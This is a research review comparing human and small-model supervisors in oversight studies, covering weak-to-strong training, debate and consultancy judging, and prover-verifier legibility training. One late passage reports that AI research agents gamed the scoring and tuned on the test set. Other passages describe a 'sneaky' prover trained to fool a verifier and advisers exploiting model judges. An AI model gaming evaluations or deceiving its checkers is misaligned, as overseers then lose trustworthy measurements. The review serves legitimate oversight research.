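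The chess study reveals a problem with comparing people to small models. When many people label a task, their individual mistakes can cancel out, whereas a single small model's biases affect every item. In the matched experiment outlined earlier, 24 people share the labelling of a task, while each small model labels all of it. The human labels could produce a better student simply because they came from more labellers. Researchers could reduce this difference by training several small models on different data and dividing the items among them.

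Some methods need more than one supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) presents one in which the student learns how much weight to give each of several small models. The student usually gave the most weight to the best model, without being told which it was. It might identify the most reliable people equally well, but if each person labeled only 100 items, it would have much less data about each of them.

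Another response to unreliable labels is to ask people only about items they can judge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes this approach, called easy-to-hard generalization, as training an evaluator on easier problems and using it to supervise harder ones. The human labels can then be mostly correct, but the evaluator may not generalize to the harder problems. A small model could stand in for the human supervisors here too, but it may find different items easy. Researchers would have to choose items that humans find easy, or the experiment would test a different kind of generalization.

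### Simulated supervisors and real ones

Research on learning to defer has compared simulated and real people directly. A learning-to-defer system decides which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. To decide well, it needs a model of when that person is likely to be right. In *Improving Learning-to-Defer Algorithms Through Fine-Tuning*, Raman and Yee (2021) asked whether it helps to fine-tune this model to the individual who will receive the cases.

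The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories of animals and vehicles. The simulated experts were always right on the first k categories and guessed on the rest. The real experts were 11 people from an existing set of human annotations. The experiments compared three approaches: no fine-tuning, fine-tuning on the individual's answers, and self-training, which adds the model's own confident predictions to the training data.

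With the simulated experts, fine-tuning made the system better at predicting when the expert would be right, especially when the expert knew only a few categories. But it did not consistently make the whole system more accurate. With the real annotators, fine-tuning did not consistently improve even the predictions. When it did improve them, the whole system also became more accurate 75% of the time.

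Among these studies, this result comes closest to a failure of sign agreement, since a method helped with simulated people but not reliably with real ones. Raman and Yee suggest that real people have subtler strengths and weaknesses, which are harder to learn. Some of the difference could also be due to the amount of data. The simulated experts labelled 500 images each and the real ones only 200, with half of each set used for fine-tuning. People probably make few mistakes on such images, so 100 answers would contain very few errors to learn from.

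The simulation was also much cruder than a small language model. The simulated expert knew some categories perfectly and guessed on the others, a pattern of errors that almost any algorithm could find. A trained model makes more complicated mistakes and may be a better substitute for a human supervisor.

The choice of simulated errors can affect which methods look useful. Students trained on a small model's labels often get worse late in training, but Burns and colleagues found that students trained on labels with random errors at the same rate often kept improving throughout. A researcher who used only random errors would probably conclude that stopping early is pointless, even though it helps with the small model's labels. A similar test could be run easily on image datasets with labels from real annotators. A researcher could train one classifier with several methods on people's labels,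 on a small model's labels and on labels with random errors at the same rate, then compare how the methods rank in each case. This would show how much rankings can depend on the source of the errors, though it would not involve language models.

Papers on scalable oversight can also use the word "human" for labels that no person supplied. The method that Yin and colleagues propose relies on specialists who can rule out an answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist, for example, might say that a case is not heart disease. For a question with K options, the method picks one option at random and asks the relevant specialist whether it is correct. A "no" shows that one option is wrong. From many such answers, the method estimates the accuracy of an AI system:

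accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Here q is the share of these questions on which the system did not choose the option the specialist ruled out. With four options and q = 0.9, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%.

In the experiments, however, Yin and colleagues took the specialists' answers from the benchmarks' answer keys because, they say, collecting labels on tasks beyond human ability would have been too expensive. The simulated specialists were therefore never wrong or unsure. Real specialists sometimes would be, and their errors would affect the accuracy estimate. If they mistakenly rejected the correct option one time in ten, independently of the system's own errors, a system with a true accuracy of 70% would appear to have about 64%. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may give biased or uncertain answers, and point to existing techniques for handling such labels. Their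 results support the mathematics of the method and show that specialists' labels could guide an automated search for better AI systems, but they are not evidence about human supervisors.

### How the studies compare

The table counts only methods that use the supervisor's labels or answers.

| Study | Supervisor | Methods compared | Claim about small-model results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and Li | Crowdworkers, and a small model trained on their labels | 2 with both supervisors | Students perform about equally well with either; one case of sign agreement |
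| Afzali and colleagues | Crowdworkers, and small models trained on their labels | 3 ways of learning from preferences; confidence filtering and weighting with small models only | Whether small-model labels can replace human ones; no test of whether confidence methods carry over to people |
| Wen and colleagues, blog posts | Five freelancers | 1 | How much of the gap a student recovers with human labels, though the labels were close to chance |
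| Zhang and colleagues | Chess players below a rating limit | 1, at several temperatures | Whether students copy human errors; no small-model supervisor |
| Raman and Yee | Simulated experts and 11 real annotators | 3 | Sign agreement, which did not hold reliably, though the simulation was not a small model |
| Yin and colleagues | Simulated specialists who are never wrong | Several ways of estimating accuracy | None, because no people took part |

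## Human and model judges compared in debate and consultancy

A supervisor who cannot judge an answer alone may do better with help from an AI model, and debate and consultancy are two ways to provide that help. In debate, two AI advisers argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. These experiments usually don't train a student on the judge's verdicts, so they measure the judge's accuracy instead of PGR. Several teams have tried the same protocols with people and with language models as judges, so the results are direct evidence on whether models can stand in for people.

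In most of these studies, the consultant argues for the correct answer half of the time and for a wrong answer the other half. The judge's accuracy then depends on telling the two cases apart:

accuracy = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

The judge believes a share a of correct consultants and a share b of wrong ones. A judge who believes every consultant scores 50%, the same as one who guesses. An accuracy of 60% means the judge believes correct consultants 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

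### Questions about a story the judge cannot read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested human and model judges on QuALITY, the story questions used in the sandwiching trial. Each question had two possible answers, one correct and one tempting but wrong. Only the advisers could read the whole story. They could quote from it, and a tool showed judges which quotes matched the text. Each session lasted three rounds, with at most 900 words of argument.

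In the main comparison, copies of GPT-4 Turbo served as the advisers. They wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. The researchers recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. The human judges' questions came from a pool of 200, and the largest set for the model judges had 400.

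| Protocol | People | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate ranked first, consultancy second and no help last with both human and model judges. Debate added 28 points over no help for both, but consultancy added 18 points for people and only 6 for models. By the formula above, people accepted the consultant's answer 56 points more often when it was correct than when it was wrong, compared with 8 points for models. Debate therefore led consultancy by 10 points with people and 22 with models. Testing only model judges would have identified the better protocol but overstated its advantage with people by more than a factor of two.

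The matching order is weak evidence by itself, since two unrelated rankings of three protocols match one time in six. A judge who cannot read the story and gets no help can do little better than guess, so almost any useful help would beat that baseline. Only the comparison between debate and consultancy could easily have gone either way.

The model judges also lacked only the story and were otherwise about as capable as the advisers, so they were not weak in the sense used in weak-to-strong research. Less capable judge models were less accurate on the same debates, and the team advised other researchers to use a judge at least as good as GPT-4 Turbo, because trivial features of an argument easily misled weaker ones. This is a problem for anyone who wants a small model to stand in for a human judge. The researchers also had to show each debate twice, with the debaters in opposite orders, because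 the models' verdicts depended on the order, and to limit the length of arguments, because the models favoured long ones.

An earlier study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), shows how much the result depends on the advisers. It used the same kind of story questions and only human judges, but the advisers were either people or GPT-4. With human advisers, judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 advisers, they were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

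The AI advisers quoted the story less than half as densely as the human advisers did. In AI debates, 35% of the quoted material had already been quoted in the same debate, compared with 3% in human debates. The AI consultants were much worse than the human ones at arguing for a wrong answer, which made consultancy easier for the judge. Khan and colleagues later found that debate led consultancy by 10 points when the AI advisers were more persuasive. Anyone who compares human judges from one study with model judges from another could therefore mistake a difference between advisers for a difference between judges.

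The judges also varied a lot in accuracy. In the debates between people, the better half of Michael and colleagues' judges were all at least 90% accurate, and the top two, both members of the research team, were right in all 36 debates they judged. One member of the team thought more careful judges would have avoided many of the errors in debates, but not the errors in consultancy. Debate's lead over consultancy could therefore be larger with careful judges than with hurried ones.

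Giving two kinds of judge the same transcripts is the cleanest way to compare them. The 2024 team did this informally by running its GPT-4 judge on the human advisers' transcripts from the 2023 study, and reported the result in an online discussion but not in the paper. GPT-4 was more accurate with debate than with consultancy, as the human judges had been, and it agreed with them much more often in debate. The team gave no figures, so the size of debate's advantage is unknown.

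Even this check is limited, because the human debaters were writing for human judges. A member of the team expected debaters who knew they were facing a model judge to try strange adversarial tactics, and would not have been surprised if some worked. Current models are probably harder to fool this way than GPT-4 was, but advisers trained to win over a model judge could still learn tricks that would fail with people.

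### Disputed claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested a topic on which people already hold strong opinions. Judges had to decide whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The answers for the 121 claims were based on scientific papers. GPT-4o played the advisers, who could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges saw only the arguments.

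Half of the 68 human judges had mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. They gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after hearing the advisers. Each protocol had 448 sessions. The model judges were Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weights model, and GPT-4o, both with and without personas. Each persona described a person in the human study for the model to imitate, including their age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19.

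| Judge | Accuracy with debate | Lead over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All people | 70.1% | 10.1 |
| People with mainstream views | 71.1% | 15.2 |
| Sceptics | 69.0% | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7% | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% | between 0 and 19 |
| GPT-4o with a persona, advisers unaware of it | 77.3% | between 0 and 19 |
| GPT-4o with a persona, advisers aware of it | 78.5% | between 0 and 19 |

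With debate, people and both models without personas were right about 70% of the time. With consultancy, people were right 60.0% of the time and Qwen only 51.7%, so Qwen could barely tell correct consultants from wrong ones. Debate's lead over consultancy was therefore almost twice as large with Qwen as with people, much like the difference in the story experiment. Like people, every model judge did better with debate than with consultancy.

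Debate's lead over consultancy with human judges is probably overstated. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more carefully selected. Comparing how much each group's accuracy changed from its own first verdicts partly corrects for this. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%, so the lead shrinks to 8.3 points. This adjusts for the debate judges' higher initial accuracy, but not for any greater skill at following an argument.

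Debate's lead differed more between the two groups of people than between people and Qwen. It was 10.5 points larger for people with mainstream views than for sceptics, and 8.9 points larger for Qwen than for people overall. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13). If it is real, a study that recruited only sceptics would have found a small lead for debate, and one that recruited only people with mainstream views would have found a lead close to Qwen's.

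Personas raised GPT-4o's accuracy with debate by 7 to 9 points, which Rahman and colleagues see as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced AI. They may be right, but a judge that does better than people may not be a good stand-in for them. Predicting human results depends mainly on whether the persona makes the model reach the same verdicts as people.

The evidence is mixed on whether personas make GPT-4o judge more like a person. In consultancy, they clearly helped, raising its agreement with the human verdict from 52.2% of claims to 64.7%. In debate, they made GPT-4o more accurate but slightly lowered its agreement with the human verdict, from 67.9% to 66.1%. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time on true-or-false claims would agree on 58% by chance, so 67.9% reflects some shared judgment. Because the persona judges were more accurate, their chance agreement with people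 would be about 61%, which makes 66.1% weaker evidence of shared judgment.

GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people far more often in debate than in consultancy, as in the informal GPT-4 check on the story questions. This may be because a debate opponent points out the weaknesses in an argument, so every judge has the same objections to consider. In a consultancy, judges must find the weaknesses themselves, and a person and a model may notice different ones. Small-model results may therefore predict human results more reliably for debate than for consultancy.

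In the conference version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues also report results for claims about climate change. When people judged, debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The direction is the same, but a 4-point lead is small enough that a difference in who took part could explain much of it.

### Model judges on a wider range of tasks

Both experiments hid the evidence from the judge, but a supervisor of a very capable AI system might have all the evidence and still be unable to follow the reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, covered more of these cases. It used nine tasks with 128 questions each, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. The main advisers were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model,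 to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The judge models were explicitly stand-ins for humans, and no people took part.

Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the judge could not see the source text. On most of the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone, even for judges that were weaker than the advisers but still fairly capable. Khan and colleagues had also found that debate did no better than a direct answer in a few trials without hidden text.

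It is unclear whether people would also gain so little on those tasks. Kenton and colleagues suspect that using models as judges put debate at a disadvantage, because developers train and test models mostly on answering questions directly and much less on judging an argument between two advisers. If that is right, people could gain more from debate than models do. The story experiment does not support this, since people and models both gained 28 points over judging without help, but the unaided judges there had almost no information. A useful human test would use mathematics or logic questions that the judges can read in full.

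The team proposes fine-tuning models to judge debates and comparing them with human judges. Training a model on correct verdicts should make it more accurate, but could also make it less like a person, as the persona judges became in debate. A model meant to predict how people would do would be better trained on people's verdicts, including their mistakes, and then tested on protocols it has not seen.

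Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. The model judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judges accepted correct choices slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. In training, a judge that accepts whatever answer the consultant chooses would reinforce the consultant's mistakes.

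### Judging code

In 2024, researchers at New York University tested whether debate helps people who lack the skill a task requires. They showed non-programmers a short program and an input, and asked which of two outputs the program would produce. The judges could search the web. In each of two pilots, five people judged ten debates and ten consultancies. The first pilot used easy problems with GPT-4 Turbo as the adviser, and the second used harder problems with Claude 3 Opus.

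The researchers dropped the project because the advisers could not argue well for wrong answers. On the easy problems they argued incompetently for wrong answers, and on the hard ones they made too many mistakes even when defending the correct answer. Claude 3 Opus also refused to help if the prompt hinted at deception. Giving the dishonest adviser a doctored step-by-step record of the program running made little difference. Because people did well in consultancy, the researchers concluded that their advisers were not persuasive enough for a fair test.

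They did not regard this as evidence against debate, and the pilots could not have settled the question. With ten sessions of each kind and a true accuracy of 80% in both, the measured difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The judges had also practised judging debates in the story experiment, and they visited fewer than one website per session on average.

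*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied code and logic tasks with model judges only. In debate, one model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second model, the critic, can agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Consultancy has no critic. The code task used 976 competition problems, and the logic task used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few grids of coloured squares. The score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, which does not reward a judge for giving the same verdict every time.

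| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The gain on code ranges from zero to 14 points depending on the models, and the two smallest judges got no measurable benefit. A team that used Qwen3-4B as its stand-in for people would have concluded that debate is useless for code, while one using Qwen3.5-35B would have concluded that it helps a lot. The advisers also changed from pair to pair, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole difference.

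Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions to explain why debate helped in only some pairs. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Both conditions held in the three pairs where debate helped, and neither held in the other two. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs cannot establish a general rule, but their explanation suggests measuring both conditions with human judges. A capable critic would easily beat non-programmers at spotting faulty code, but non-programmers might not be able to check its claims. If the critic offers an input on which the program fails, they could perhaps run the program on it, but they could not trace the code by hand.

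In the logic experiments, Gemini 3 Flash gained 14 points from debate even though it solved only 12.5% of the puzzles on its own. This is mildly encouraging for non-experts. However, a judge who cannot solve a puzzle may still be able to check whether a proposed rule fits the example grids, and non-programmers may find nothing as easy to check in a program.

The abandoned pilots and the positive results with model judges are not evidence that people and models disagree, because the pilots produced no usable estimate and the experiments differed in many other ways. The human judges chose between two outputs, while the model judges assessed complete solutions. The pilots failed because one adviser had to defend a wrong answer, whereas Elasky and colleagues let both models argue for the position they judged correct. Their advisers were also two years newer. The most useful next experiment would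 probably be to show the 2026 transcripts to non-programmers and to working programmers. To reduce the reading, the researchers could show them only the critic's opening statement, which alone gave the model judges nearly all of the benefit.

### An adviser who is usually right

A consultant who is wrong half the time is convenient for an experiment but unlike most AI systems, which people use because they are usually right. This error rate also makes consultancy easy to beat. In the COVID-19 experiment, people sided with 84% of the correct consultants and 63% of the wrong ones. If those rates stayed the same with a consultant who was right three times in four, people's accuracy would be 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.37, or about 72%. That is slightly above the 70% they reached with debate, so consultancy could outperform debate without any change in the judges.

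Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this more realistic case with people. They first reanalysed the exam questions from the sandwiching trial, on which people who could consult a model had beaten both the model and people working alone. People were significantly less likely to answer correctly when they exchanged more than one message with the model, and a replication found the same pattern. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that questioning the model closely contributed to people's success in the original trial.

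The people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose they knew 26% of the answers for certain and the model got 66% of the others right, the same as its score in the trial. They would match the trial's result of 75% (0.26 + 0.74 × 0.66) without finding any errors in the model's reasoning. With a model that was right 95% of the time, the same knowledge would add only about one point. Long conversations might have gone badly because people asked more about the hard questions, so the reanalysis does not prove that questioning the model did harm. But it does weaken the trial as evidence that non-experts can supervise a model more capable than they are.

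Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people recruited through Prolific answered difficult two-option questions that GPT-4 got right 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it, and the other half talked to it without reading them first. The researchers expected the arguments to make people more accurate, because considering the opposite view is a standard remedy for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

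Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage. It improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, but when a model is right three times in four, a small loss of trust in its correct answers can cancel a much larger gain on its wrong ones. If an experiment used a consultant who is wrong half the time, the wrong answers would count twice as much, and the same protocol could look successful.

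In the second experiment, people read long answers by GPT-4 and then researched them online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims, but again did no better overall. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This is worrying because a laboratory would normally treat research as a safeguard and tend to trust a confident judge more.

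The people in the COVID-19 experiment had a similar problem with a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy and improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate. A judge who always answered 50% would score 0.25, which is better than people scored after consultancy.

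A model judge would probably show part of this failure. In the Google DeepMind experiments, model judges found a consultant who had chosen the wrong answer as convincing as one who had chosen the right one. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that consultancy made model judges agree with the proposer more often, whether or not the proposer was correct. Both results concern deference to the adviser, and neither shows whether a model would grow more confident in a wrong answer by doing its own research. A model would probably differ from a person here, because a person may stop at the first page that seems to confirm the answer, while a model can easily read many pages. However, a small model may have learned the same false belief as the adviser from similar training data, and would then become more confident for that reason instead.

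A fairly small experiment could test this. Researchers could give a model judge the same answers, tell it that the adviser is usually right, and ask how likely each answer is to be correct before and after a fixed number of web searches. They could then compare how much the model's confidence in wrong answers changes with how much people's does. A second group of judges, both people and models, should search before seeing the adviser's answer. If people's confidence in wrong answers rises only when they see the answer first, but the model's rises either way, then people and the model have different weaknesses, and a remedy that works for the model may not help people.

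### Comparison by comparison

In every comparison that researchers have tested with both human and model judges, the effect had the same direction for both. This is stronger evidence than there is for training methods, but it is narrower than the number of rows in the table suggests, because three of the comparisons come from one experiment and a fourth uses the same kind of story question. Nearly every judge does better with debate than with a consultant who is wrong half the time, so agreement on that comparison is weak evidence that human and model judges would agree about protocols closer in quality. The size of the effect matched less well. In the two experiments that reported debate's lead over consultancy for both kinds of judge, the lead was about twice as large with model judges.

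| Comparison | People | Models | Same sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate and no help, hidden story (Khan and colleagues) | +28 | +28 | Yes |
| Consultancy and no help, hidden story (Khan and colleagues) | +18 | +6 | Yes |
| Debate and consultancy, hidden story (Khan and colleagues) | +10 | +22 | Yes |
| Debate and consultancy, hidden story, human advisers (Michael and colleagues, and the later GPT-4 check) | +10 | Positive, size not reported | Yes |
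| Debate and consultancy, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | +10.1 | +19.0 with Qwen2.5-7B, positive with the others | Yes |
| Debate and consultancy, nine tasks (Kenton and colleagues) | No human judges | Positive on all nine | Unknown |
| Debate and consultancy, code (New York University pilots; Elasky and colleagues) | No usable estimate | +14.0, +1.4 and −0.2 | Unknown |
| Arguments for both answers and conversation alone (Recchia and colleagues) | No overall gain | No model judges | Unknown |

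## Methods tuned on small models and then tried on people or larger models

The debate experiments compared protocols that researchers had fixed in advance. A laboratory might instead train a model or search for a method until the small model's results look good. A proxy that ranks existing methods well can then become misleading, because the search selects anything that raises the score, including tricks that work on the small model but not on people.

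OpenAI trained a model to produce output that a small checker model would accept, then showed that output to people. Anthropic had AI agents search for weak-to-strong methods on small models, then tried one of those methods on a much larger model.

### Training a model against a small checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted a model's solutions to be easy for people to check, a property they call legibility. During training, a model called the prover wrote step-by-step solutions to grade-school maths problems. A smaller model, the verifier, took the place of people and scored how likely each solution was to be correct. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the prover's pretraining used about a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's.

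The ideal result has two parts. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always accepts them. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. Real models can only approximate this, so the researchers trained one prover to play two roles, depending on its instructions. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover tries to write wrong ones that convince it. Each round has three steps:

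1. Train a verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers. In the first round, the solutions come from the starting prover. In later rounds, some come from the helpful and sneaky provers of earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover against this verifier with reinforcement learning, assigning it one of the two roles at random.
3. Add the new solutions to the next verifier's training data. Both models then start again from their original state.

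The researchers compute the reward by taking a batch of solutions that the prover wrote for one problem in one role and subtracting the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. If a solution scores above average, its reward is the difference when it fits the role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) and minus the difference when it doesn't. Solutions at or below the average get −1. If four solutions score 1, 2, 3 and 6, for example, the average is 3. If the last one is correct, its reward is 3 in the helpful role and −3 in the sneaky role. The other three get −1 whether or not they are correct, so the helpful prover isn't rewarded for a correct solution that the verifier scores low.

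At first the sneaky prover easily finds wrong solutions that fool the verifier. The next verifier learns from those solutions, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones, which takes longer in later rounds. Its mistakes also become subtler. Early solutions often contain several obvious errors, while later ones can be sound apart from a single wrong step.

The results depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover's, measured by pretraining compute. Training went similarly with verifiers from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were also hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the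 cause. Still, a team that had tried only one of these extremes might have concluded that the method does not work.

### The test on people

After the training, 75 contractors judged solutions to problems from the test set, with 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions, worked for at most four hours, and never learned which of their judgments were right. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgments.

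Over the rounds of training, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and needed less time to label them correctly. The paper plots both trends but doesn't give the values. By the end, the solutions were as legible as the starting prover's, and many more of them were correct. If legibility rose over the rounds but ended where it started, the early rounds must have lowered it. Overall, the method seems to have preserved legibility rather than increased it while the model improved.

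Kirchner and colleagues compared the helpful prover with one trained only to get the right answer. People became slower and less accurate at judging the second prover's solutions. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. But the helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy from training as the other prover, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax.

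This is direct evidence that training against a small model can help people. The prover had many chances during training to exploit the verifier's weaknesses, but people could still judge its solutions about as well as before. The human test also came after the training and used new problems, as it should.

Some of the advantage over training for correctness alone may come from the design of the test. The correctness-only prover wrote longer and longer solutions, solving each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. A 45-second limit penalises length even when the text is clear. The scoring may also have exaggerated the contractors' errors. The researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, but asked contractors whether the whole solution was valid, so a contractor who rejected bad reasoning that reached the right answer would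 apparently have been marked wrong.

The time limit is an imperfect substitute for lack of skill, as in the maths task outlined for a matched experiment, because it mainly causes errors of haste. A person supervising a system more capable than any expert might have plenty of time and still not follow the argument. Clear layout and short steps help a hurried reader, but may do little for one who lacks the necessary knowledge. The experiment also used only one dataset, with fairly standard solutions and a known answer for every problem. Kirchner and colleagues expected that training on many subjects might help legibility carry over to areas without known answers, but they did not test this.

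### Rewards that people barely tested

The main human test covered only one version of the method, but the researchers also trained provers with two other rewards. One of these gave the prover the verifier's score if the solution fitted the prover's role, and a fixed penalty otherwise. With this reward, the sneaky prover did not consistently take longer to fool the verifier in later rounds. The researchers suspect that the two roles developed such different styles that the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths. They chose not to show these solutions to people, so nobody knows whether people would have found them legible.

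The other reward was the verifier's score alone, with no roles, much as ordinary RLHF uses the reward model's score. Each round ended when fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct, because by then the prover had learned to get high scores from the verifier with wrong solutions. Later rounds generally took longer to reach that point, so the verifier was becoming harder to exploit. But people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions.

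The method appears to improve results with the small model but not with people. However, the evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot with only ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Practice could have made them better at the later rounds, or fatigue could have made them worse and hidden a real gain in legibility.

In the same pilot, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues took this as a sign that solutions that fool a small verifier also fool people. That is plausible, but fatigue could produce the same decline. A better test would give people solutions from all three rewards in random order and compare their results with the verifier's.

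### Later work without people

Two years later, researchers were still improving legibility for small models without checking whether people benefited. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to legibility training by using two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and accuracy after translation was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. Kim and Lee also trained a prover with a method similar to the original, and it reached only 22.3%.

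Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, and they list human evaluation as future work. Human evaluation matters because the solver gets 43% of the problems wrong and the translator has to present those answers too. The reward penalises the translator for making a wrong answer convincing to the verifier, but only a human test could show whether translations of wrong answers also fail to convince people.

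*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) also used small models to measure legibility. It gave two small models the first part of a larger model's reasoning and checked whether they could reach the right answer from it. Both small models produced nearly the same ranking of 12 reasoning models. This is reassuring if the goal is to help weak models monitor stronger ones, as it largely is in this paper, but the two small models may share weaknesses that people lack.

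### AI agents searching for better methods

The Anthropic project searched for training methods instead of training one model against a checker. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student. The main task was to pick the better of two chat replies. The training data came from two public collections of rated replies, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the tests also included comparisons from other sources.

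Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods: training on the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, getting labels from the student without a supervisor, and teaching the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing results and code through a forum, and reached 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

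The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The team acknowledges that this turned the test set into a validation set, because the agents were choosing methods by their scores on it. The agents also gamed the scoring in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some of the 0.97 may therefore reflect a good fit to that test set.

The team tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging maths answers and computer programs. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic's summary. The second had 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. The second method relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate on code than on maths.

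The maths result suggests that most of the 0.97 was not due to luck on the chat test set. But one of the two methods failed on code, even with the same supervisor and student models. Ranking the methods on chat alone would not have revealed this.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

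The method tries to correct the supervisor's labels before the student learns from them. The untrained student compares the two replies, using several prompts and showing the replies in both orders. The method then estimates how reliable each weak label is, from signs such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the student agrees with the label. Bayes' rule combines the two judgments into a new label. The student trains on the new labels, and its improved predictions help correct the labels again.

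Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. The method estimates that, on comparisons like this, the supervisor picks B 70% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The new probability that A is better is:

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.70

The student now trains towards A, although the supervisor chose B. If the student had no preference, it would start at 0.5 and the result would be 0.36, which still favours B. The method can override the supervisor's choice only if the student already has fairly strong and accurate preferences.

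Wen and colleagues report that in the production trial, the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels usefully. They suspect that they failed to elicit the model's full capability, since they asked only for a single-token choice between A and B. Letting the model reason first might have worked better. They also note that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets used in the search.

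Both explanations are plausible, and one trial cannot distinguish between them. The trial also used a lower-scoring method than the best one found. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as the label-correction method, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the original search. It is unknown whether the method that scored 0.97 would have helped Sonnet 4.

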